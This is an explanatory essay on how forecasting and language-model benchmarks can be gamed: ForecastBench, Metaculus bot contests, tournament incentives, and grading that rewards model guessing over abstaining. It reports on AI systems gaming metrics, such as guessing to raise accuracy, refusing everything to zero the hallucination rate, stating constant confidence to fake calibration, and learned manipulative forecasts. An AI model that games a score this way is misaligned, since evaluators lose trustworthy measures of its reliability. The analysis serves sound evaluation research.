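| 2 | 100% | 4.9 |
| 3 | 87% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.3 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.06 |

Kučinskas and colleagues likewise found that the best report was already very close to the truth with ten questions. ForecastBench uses hundreds. They aren't all independent, since the benchmark's original design included questions about the same data series at up to eight dates, but even a few dozen independent questions would leave almost nothing to gain from misreporting.

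The benchmark averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the ranking of forecasts already submitted doesn't change, which is why the mistake was easy to make. But a formula that preserves the order of any set of final scores can still change which forecast a person should submit, because the forecaster doesn't yet know the outcomes and has to average over them.

If the benchmark had taken the square root for each question before averaging, its score would have been one minus the average absolute error for any number of questions. Someone who believed 70% would have gained 12 points by saying 100% every time, more than four times the 2.7-point gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems. The ranking could also have changed without anyone deliberately exaggerating, as it did when a constant forecast of 0% beat a well-informed expert.

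The new scale did change the estimate of when AI would catch up with superforecasters. The institute had been making this estimate by drawing a straight line through the best AI scores over time. That line reached the superforecasters' score in March 2027 on the Brier score and in May 2027 on the Brier Index. The dates differed even though the forecasts were the same, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

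### Why small distortions matter more now

When ForecastBench began, its results could have survived a fairly crude score. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, compared people and language models on 200 questions, and the superforecasters beat the best model with a p-value below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two were really equally good.)

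The gap closed sooner than in either straight-line projection. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

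These p-values mean that the data can't distinguish the two groups, but they don't show that the groups are equal. The superforecasters also last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare their results with those of AI systems answering different questions later. It acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, adds that the benchmark's superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and update their forecasts together.

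Good Judgment also complains about copying, citing an earlier finding by the institute that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. Copying a good market price is a sensible strategy under any proper score, so this alone doesn't mean that the score is at fault. But part of the design that Karger and colleagues described was improper. Until a market question was resolved, the benchmark scored a forecast by its squared distance from the latest crowd forecast. Under that rule, someone who believes the probability is 70% but expects the crowd forecast to be 60% gets the best expected score by reporting 60%. Reporting 70% instead worsens their expected score by 0.01, which is more than half of the 0.017 gap in Brier scores between superforecasters and the best AI systems in early 2026. The incentive disappears for resolved questions, which are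 scored against the actual outcome.

Metaculus has professional forecasters compete with bots each season, so its human baseline doesn't go out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how many points per question a team of the best bots finished behind the professionals.

| Season | Professionals' lead over the bot team |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | 8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 |
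| Q2 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead has a p-value of 0.935, so it is not evidence that the professionals were better. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as a place where people still won "by a large margin", but that no longer holds for the team comparison. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. But AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a separate Metaculus contest that ended in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

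A flaw worth one point per question would have made little difference in 2025, when the professionals led by about 20 points, but it could have changed which side finished ahead in summer 2026.

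## How can a forecaster game a proper score?

Under a proper score, forecasters can't expect to do better than by reporting their true beliefs, provided they forecast a given event, can't influence it and want only the best expected score. These conditions often don't hold. Forecasters may want to finish first in a contest, may choose which events to forecast, or may know that people will act on their forecasts. Even a strictly proper score can then reward a dishonest forecast or give a good result to someone with no skill.

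### Prizes for first place

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the best Brier score wins a prize. Alice forecasts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't. Alice has the best expected score but can't win. She could raise her chance from zero to one half by forecasting 0% or 100%, as Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*. Because finishing last is no worse than finishing second, a forecaster can benefit from a more variable score, even if it is worse on average.

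The best misreport depends on what rivals report. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) give the example of two forecasters who compete for a prize. The first believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 91% instead, she wins if the event happens, which raises that chance to 80%.

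When the forecast is a number, a forecaster can raise their chance of winning by changing it slightly. Suppose three forecasters know that a quantity is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If they all say 0.5, each wins a third of the time, but if one of them goes slightly below 0.5, that forecaster wins almost half the time.

Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, to forecast US college basketball games. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

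Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated how much this kind of strategy can gain. A perfect forecaster, who knew the exact distribution behind every question, competed against 30 less skilled forecasters on five numerical questions. When the perfect forecaster reported honestly, they finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, not much better than the roughly 10% expected from luck. Distorting one forecast raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. Distorting one forecast gained much less when there were about ten questions.

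Luck averages out over many questions only if their outcomes are largely independent. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn that the questions used to test language models may not meet this condition. In September 2024, for example, many questions about the US economy and politics in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. A system that assumed one winner and adjusted all its forecasts to match had a good chance of topping the ranking, while one that honestly averaged over both possibilities would probably have come somewhere in the middle.

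In one example, a hidden fair coin decides whether every later flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Nobody sees the hidden coin, so the honest forecast for each flip is 50%. Two forecasters instead bet on the hidden coin, one by always saying 67% and the other by always saying 33%.

| Forecast for every flip | Average log score if heads is likelier | If tails is likelier | Overall |
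|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | **−0.64** | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | **−0.69** |
| 33% | −0.87 | **−0.64** | −0.75 |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but almost never wins. With 100 coin flips, a forecaster who reports 50% comes first only if between 42 and 58 land heads, which happens about 4% of the time. More flips make this even less likely.

Paleka and colleagues think it unclear whether current models bet like this, because a model's forecasts are often inconsistent with each other. Even if no model does it on purpose, a developer who tests many systems and keeps the best may pick one whose bias happened to match the election result. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that any one election is uncertain in only one of them.

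### Drawing lots for the prize

Witkowski and colleagues proved that if forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, no contest can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. There are infinitely many possible forecasts but only finitely many combinations of outcomes and winners, so some different forecasts must give a contestant the same chance of winning.

They therefore give the prize by lottery. Let $R_i$ be one minus forecaster $i$'s Brier score. With $n$ forecasters, the chance that $i$ wins is

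$$\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\right).$$

These chances always add up to 1. Forecasters can't change their rivals' scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by getting the best expected Brier score, which requires an honest report. The table shows how the forecaster who believes 80% rates her chances against a rival who says 90%.

| Her report | Chance if the best score wins | Chance in the lottery |
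|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | **50.5%** |
| 91% | **80%** | 49.9% |

Forecasters now do best by reporting honestly, but the winner is chosen almost at random. In a contest with 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster whose rivals were always completely wrong would have only a 2% chance of winning. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no contest that rewards honest forecasts can favour the better forecaster more strongly than this one does without sometimes favouring the worse one.

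With many events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, and the forecasters treat them that way, honesty is still the best strategy and the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as events are added. But Frongillo and colleagues showed that the number of events needed with $n$ forecasters grows in proportion to $n\log n$, compared with $\log n$ if honest forecasters are ranked by total score. For 100 forecasters, their formulas guarantee a 95% chance of picking someone within 0.1 of the best accuracy after about 444,000 events with lotteries, or 1,500 with total scores and honest reports. Fewer events may be enough in practice, but Landgraf's contest had 442 entrants and the equivalent of only 2,278 yes-or-no events.

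Frongillo and colleagues found a method that needs fewer events by allowing a little dishonesty. The organiser still draws the winner at random, with chances that depend on total scores but change only gradually as any one forecast changes. Forecasters may gain by misreporting slightly, but straying more than a small margin from their true belief lowers their chance of winning. The number of events needed again grows only with $\log n$.

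A lottery doesn't help if contestants care more about their place in the ranking than about the prize. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous in that case, though the organiser might then have to offer more money.

### Choosing easy questions

The uncertainty term in the expected Brier score, $p(1-p)$, is 0.25 for a coin toss and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain. An expert who knows the exact probabilities and forecasts only events with a 40% chance therefore averages 0.24. A beginner who says 0% for events with a 2% chance averages 0.02.

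*Can you cheat the Brier score?* describes a hypothetical rival to Metaculus that asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2020, while Metaculus asks about 2030. The rival's users would get better scores without being more skilled.

Sempere and Lawsen worked out which questions a forecaster should avoid to protect a good average. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 should skip any event with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know the probability exactly. A forecast between 30% and 70% would worsen their average whatever happened.

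The simplest repair is to make everyone answer the same questions. Where this is impractical, a site can use relative scores, which subtract the crowd's score on each question from the forecaster's. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly on each question they answer, because a single forecaster has little or no effect on the crowd's score. But they can raise their *average* relative score by skipping questions where they expect to beat the crowd by less than usual. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event won't happen, forecasting 0% improves on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observed that good forecasters typically beat the crowd by at least 0.05.

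Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes the reason to skip such questions, but it can reward copying. Suppose two people forecast 20% and 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Someone who knows nothing about the question can submit the average forecast of 50% and score 0.25, which is better by 0.09. The gain is the same if the event doesn't happen. The average forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the individual scores. Scoring people against the crowd's combined forecast, instead of its average score, removes this gain.

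Relative scores also give forecasters a reason to keep useful information from rivals. When Sempere and Lawsen checked, eight of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 16% or fewer of the questions they answered. This is weak evidence, since writing comments takes time, but one top-ten forecaster reported commenting less after realising that it was better not to share. A forecaster could even open fake accounts and submit bad forecasts to make the crowd easier to beat. One possible fix is to pay a group according to its joint score, so that everyone gains from sharing.

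Difficulty adjustment extends relative scoring to forecasters who answered different questions. The organiser estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that estimate from everyone's Brier score on it. On its main leaderboard, ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), one commentator's analysis, reports that in the organisers' simulations, adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

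The adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is about the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that the average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, so a set with many such questions gives a better adjusted score. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by less than 0.001, because their questions happened to be fairly balanced.

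Published scores can also change without any new forecasts. ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its questions back to scores before converting them to its 100-point index. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, but their index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the questions became harder on average.

### Questions that can end early

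Many forecasting sites, including Good Judgment Open, let users update their forecasts until a question closes, and average the Brier score over the days the question is open. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this rule is improper when the event can close the question early.

In one example, an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. The forecaster gives one probability for the first two weeks and, if the event hasn't happened, correctly says 0% from then on.

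| Forecast for the first two weeks | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.0004 | 0.081 |
| 74% | 0.07 | 0.02 | **0.026** |

If the event happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of the score, and the forecasts for the other fifty weeks are perfect. The early forecast therefore gets 26 times more weight if the event happens than if it doesn't, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 10% gets the best expected score by reporting 74%.

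The distortion can be larger still. If an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the best report is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but this seems to be a slip, since their own formula gives 88%.)

They found a pattern like this on Good Judgment Open, where the crowd's probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 started out suspiciously high. One question isn't enough to show that the rule caused it, and they doubted that anyone had exaggerated deliberately.

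When contacted, Good Judgment said it already knew about the problem. The company had raised it during the forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, but the other participants voted to keep the rule. Good Judgment's private platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule.

The solution is to set each day's weight in advance. If a question planned for 52 weeks ends after two, those two weeks should still count for only 2/52 of a full question. The score then works like a series of daily questions with known weights, and forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe each day. The drawback is that users get little credit for correctly forecasting an early event, which surprised new users of Metaculus, which already used this rule.

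Averaging creates another problem if it starts with a user's first forecast, because the user can then improve their score by waiting for more information. Some studies fill in the crowd's forecast for the days a user missed, but waiting can still help because the crowd also improves over time. *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving steadily more weight to later errors, on the grounds that forecasting gets easier as a question nears its end. The paper compares several rules on 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters and recommends increasing the weight linearly, partly because this gives superforecasters better scores than the other rules do. That reason is rather circular, since the tournament had chosen its superforecasters by their Brier scores.

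No way of weighting scores over time helps when forecasters expect to stop caring about their scores before a question resolves. On another site, CSET-Foretell, a forecaster in the top 1% commented on a question about antitrust lawsuits that a "yes" would soon earn a lot of points, while a "no" would take years to confirm, by which time they would probably no longer care about their score.

### Copying the market price

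A forecaster who copies a trusted market price is being honest, but the evaluator learns nothing about the forecaster's own judgment.

ForecastBench shows its forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculated that submitting this price unchanged would score 70.93 on the index for market questions, which matches or beats 204 of the 273 entries on the August 2026 leaderboard. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points more than this "copier line", and the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, scored 5.67 points more. ForecastBench also runs some models itself with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still below the copier line.

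Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus thinks it fair to report these two because others had already singled them out.

The test compared the 442 entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes them as losing to the earlier price they were shown. The earlier price has a Brier score about 0.008 worse, so some of these entries may have matched or beaten it. The organisers told Dominus that they consider the later price the right comparison because systems with web access could have looked it up.

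The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have published a reply. Dominus acknowledges that the institute had already disclosed the advantage of seeing the price, and objects mainly to how others repeat its results. A close match with the price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster may independently reach a similar number.

Paleka and colleagues recommend measuring how much a system improves on the crowd's forecast. The system could then be given that forecast openly. A system that copied it would score zero, and a higher score would require information or judgment that the crowd's forecast lacks.

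### Forecasts that change the outcome

If a newspaper forecasts a run on a bank, worried readers may withdraw their money and make the run more likely. Researchers call such forecasts performative. An honest forecast must then be self-consistent, meaning it matches the probability of the event *after* people have seen the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster knows that the probability of a run would be 70% if they forecast 70%, and that every 10 points added to the forecast raise the probability by 3 points.

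| Forecast | Resulting probability of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 |
| 85% | 74.5% | **0.201** |
| 100% | 79% | 0.210 |

The forecaster does best by saying 85%, which is wrong by 10.5 points but makes the run more likely. Forecasters can expect better Brier scores on events that are closer to certain, so they can improve their score by giving up some accuracy to make the event more predictable. A small misreport adds very little penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, while the event's probability shifts in direct proportion to the misreport.

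Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper score has this problem for some relationship between forecast and outcome. It can arise even if the forecast affects the outcome only mildly and there is just one honest answer. For smooth relationships drawn at random, an honest forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never the best report.

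If a forecast influences a yes-or-no event, and raising the forecast by 10 points changes the event's probability by at most 3 points, then the report with the best expected Brier score can differ from the resulting probability by at most 15 points. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average error was equivalent to moving about 7 points of probability from one outcome to another.

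When a forecast affects the outcome, there may also be several honest answers. In one of their examples, announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would make that the true chance. The expected Brier score is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so the score gives a forecaster no reason to prefer 10%, which would probably save the bank.

If an evaluator knows how strongly forecasts can affect a yes-or-no event, they can design a proper score for which the best-scoring report is as close to honest as they like. But Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the stakes then have to vary enormously, for example from a few cents for accuracy near 50% to millions of dollars near 67%. With three or more outcomes, no proper score can bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to honest.

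Honest forecasts are still possible if the forecaster ignores their own influence. Suppose the forecaster in the bank example starts at 50%, sees that the probability of a run is now 64%, and reports that instead. The probability then rises to 68.2%, and repeating the process brings the forecast closer to 70%. Some ways of training a model work like this, and a prediction market comes close to an honest forecast if each trader is too small to move the price much. If there are several honest answers, the starting point can determine which one the process reaches.

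Another approach is to ask what would happen under each possible response to the forecast. This can give the forecaster a reason to lie if the answers determine which response people choose. Suppose a decision-maker wants a project to succeed, and its chance of success is 50% under plan A and 25% under plan B. An honest expert expects a log score of −0.69 if the decision-maker chooses A and −0.56 if they choose B, because B's outcome is easier to predict. The expert can expect a better score by claiming that A has only a 20% chance, so that the decision-maker chooses B.

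Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, solves this by asking at least two experts and subtracting the others' average score from each expert's own, as in the prize lottery. If two honest experts give the same forecasts, switching to plan B raises both their scores equally before the subtraction, so neither gains after it. Hudson proved that if the experts all know the true probabilities, the decision-maker can reliably identify the best plan by believing the most favourable forecast for each one. In a simple simulated environment, training models to compete this way made their forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned.

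## What does right-or-wrong grading reward in a language model?

Most benchmarks, the sets of test questions that developers use to compare language models, give one mark for a correct answer and none for anything else. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected mark of $p$, so a model scores best on average by giving the answer most likely to be correct, even if that answer is probably wrong. Any guess that might be correct has a higher expected mark than "I don't know".

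Suppose someone asks a model for the birthdays of 3,650 strangers. If it guesses a date each time, it will get about ten right and earn a mark for each, whereas it will earn none if it admits that it doesn't know. About 3,640 of the guesses will be wrong, but this grading doesn't deduct marks for them.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang proved that guessing beats abstaining under right-or-wrong grading. If finitely many answers are plausible and one of them is correct, at least one must have a chance above zero, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof assumes that the answer key contains a real answer. A few benchmarks deliberately break this assumption. In one on social bias, the model reads about a Christian and a Muslim both fleeing a bombing and has to say who probably planted the bomb. The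 correct answer is that nobody can tell.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive to guess is stronger in multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average. On an open question, a model gains almost nothing from guessing unless it has some idea of the answer.

### Does the grading keep models guessing?

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence. Kalai and his co-authors trace some hallucinations to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. Later training can reduce such errors, but they argue that developers choose among methods and models largely by accuracy, which favours the ones that guess.

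Their survey covered ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies out of ten, with a suggested score of 3 or 4 for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one with factual errors. The count slightly overstates the problem, because one of the nine benchmarks measures whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, where "I don't know" would hardly make sense.

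A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | **20.6%** |
| Wrong | **20.8%** | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct when told to guess | **21.8%** | 20.2% |

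o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. The last row shows that its lead came from guessing. When both models were told in the prompt that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and moved slightly ahead. The share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points and the share it got right rose by about 6, so roughly one in eleven of the new guesses was correct.

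This is good evidence that scoring by accuracy can favour the less reliable model, but weaker evidence that it causes hallucination, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower score. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* points out that changing a benchmark directly affects training only when developers train on that benchmark. For example, when a model is trained with right-or-wrong rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it gets zero for any response that doesn't contain the correct number, including an honest refusal. When developers don't train on the benchmark, the effect of changing it depends on how much they care about their scores.

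### Charging for wrong answers

The usual remedy is to subtract marks for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$. A model with confidence $p$ in its best answer expects

$$p-(1-p)L$$

from giving it. This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. An evaluator who wants answers only above a confidence of $t$ should therefore set

$$L=\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

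The last three columns show the expected mark for answering at different levels of confidence.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 version of the paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but the formula gives 3, as in the *Nature* version.)

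The evaluator learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below the threshold, as with the farmer deciding whether to cover a crop against frost. At a threshold of 75%, a model should answer whether it is 76% or 99% sure, and abstain whether it is 74% or 5% sure.

Examiners have long used such penalties, a practice known as negative marking. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams, American mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT and GRE. With five options and a quarter-mark penalty, a blind guess scores zero on average. That sets the threshold at only 20%, so a student who can rule out one option should still guess.

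In confidence-based marking, students also report how sure they are of each answer. In one scheme, they choose low, medium or high certainty. A correct answer then earns 1, 2 or 3 marks respectively, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. The best choice is low below 67% confidence, medium between 67% and 80%, and high above 80%. The examiner therefore learns which of these three ranges the student's confidence falls in, but not the exact probability.

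### Telling the model the price

Kalai and his co-authors want evaluators to state the penalty in the question, as examiners do, and to include such "open rubric" questions in popular benchmarks. Without a stated penalty, a model has no information about whether the evaluator wants caution or boldness, either of which may be right for some users. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that adding a few separate tests of uncertainty won't be enough while accuracy dominates the main leaderboards.

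Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA with and without a check for hallucinations. With the check, each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Each cell gives the average mark without the check, followed by the mark with it.

| Model | Unstated, no penalty | Unstated, penalty 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty 1 |
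|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns score the same answers. The check lowers every model's accuracy but raises its score when each error loses a mark, so the penalty alone reverses whether models score better with or without the check. Stating the penalty in the prompt also lets the models adjust their answers, and GPT-5 without the check then improves from 0.05 to 0.18.

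The third column is less informative because it tests a different check. The instructions there were never to abstain, so the researchers used a check that picked the better of the two answers. The experiment also can't show that developers would adopt the original check if benchmarks changed, only that the new scores would no longer discourage it.

The prompt stated the scoring, but the models didn't adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question.

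Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could therefore do well on open-rubric tests and still present guesses as facts in ordinary conversation. Marking every response as correct, wrong or abstained also leaves no category for hedged answers such as "probably 1912, but check". Kalai and colleagues hope evaluators will eventually be able to grade these answers too.

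Abstaining often can severely limit a model's usefulness, according to *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark about people, places and other entities on which GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions. But accuracy alone doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. On the same benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time, yet Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%. With a penalty of 1 per hallucination, Llama would score 8.8 out of 100 and Gemma −19.9.

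### How a penalty changes the rankings

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs one of the best-known benchmarks that penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ wrong ones, $p$ partly correct ones and $a$ abstentions, the main score is

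$$100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, so the threshold for answering is 50% confidence. The prompt includes a statement that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not the size of the penalty. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, $i/(p+i+a)$, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right.

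Here are four models from the launch in November 2025. The figures marked "about" follow from the others.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | **39%** | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | **39%** | 81% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | about 49% | **4.8** |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | **26%** | about −6 |

Claude 4.1 Opus came first even though it answered fewer questions correctly than Grok 4 or GPT-5. Haiku also beat GPT-5, with less than half as many correct answers. This ranking seems harsh on GPT-5, and it depends on valuing one avoided error as much as one correct answer.

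Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth of 36, so giving the same response every time would again have beaten most models. They suggest that a future version could deduct only half a mark for an error, which would lower the confidence threshold for answering to one third. Refusing everything would still score 0, but more models would score above it.

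The top scores have since risen well above zero. As of 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. It scored 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Fable got about 22% wrong. We can use these figures to work out how the two models would rank under other penalties.

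| Model | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | **68** | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | **54** | **44** |

Gemini moves ahead once the penalty for an error exceeds about half a mark. The calculation assumes that both models would give the same answers whatever the penalty, but they may answer differently if the prompt states it.

Accuracy and the main score sometimes agree. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5 set a new record on the main score in June 2026 mostly through higher accuracy, without a particularly low hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor and had a hallucination rate 14 points higher, at 50%.

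The hallucination rate is easy to game when it is the only score, because a model can bring it to zero by refusing every question. In a ranking from before the October 2026 update, Artificial Analysis listed the small model MiniCPM5-1B with the lowest rate, 1%, which means it abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it didn't get right.

The hallucination rate can even rise when a model gives a correct answer instead of abstaining. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it got wrong or declined, which is 12/20, or 60%. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the rate rises to 12/19, or 63%, because the denominator shrinks.

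This affects the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of the main score. In the example, the extra correct answer adds 0.10 points for accuracy but loses 0.16 for the hallucination rate, so the model would have scored higher by answering "I don't know". Few models are likely to be in this position, but the penalty applies whether or not a model can detect that it is. The main score would avoid the problem, since an extra correct answer always raises it.

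Most of the other tests in the index are pass-or-fail tasks, such as repairing software, where a model gets no credit for abstaining. OpenAI's complaint that tests of uncertainty carry too little weight is therefore still partly justified. It applies less to coding tasks, because automatic tests catch many wrong answers before anyone relies on them.

### Zero calibration error without self-knowledge

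Some benchmarks ask the model to state its confidence in each answer, and report calibration error alongside accuracy. Calibration error resembles the miscalibration part of the Brier score, but it averages the absolute gaps between stated confidence and the share of correct answers rather than the squared gaps.

A model that is right 40% of the time and always says it is 40% sure has a calibration error of zero. It does what Ann did when she forecast the base rate of rain every day. By comparison, another model might say it is 80% sure of half its answers, of which 70% are correct, and 20% sure of the rest, of which 10% are correct.

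| | Always says 40% | Says 80% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Calibration error | **0** | 10 points |
| Brier score | 0.24 | **0.16** |

The second model is overconfident throughout, but its confidence still helps a user pick out the answers that are more likely to be correct. Someone who keeps only the answers marked 80% gets 35 correct out of 50. The first model gives its user no way to do this. The Brier score includes resolution as well as miscalibration, so it rewards the second model for separating better answers from worse ones.

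Small samples make the constant guess look even better. Suppose a model gives ten groups of ten answers, whose true chances of being correct are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If it states these chances exactly, random variation alone still produces an average calibration error of about 10 points. If it states 50% every time, all 100 answers fall into one group, the random variation mostly cancels out, and the error averages about 3 points. The model can therefore expect a better result on this measure by stating 50% for every answer than by stating the true chances.

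Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error as a possible sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have no calibration error. A model that answered every question correctly but stated 0% confidence would have the worst possible error without hallucinating. In mid-2025, most models on the benchmark had calibration errors above 70%, which did indicate overconfidence. A large error is worth investigating, but a small one is weak evidence that a model's stated confidence is useful.

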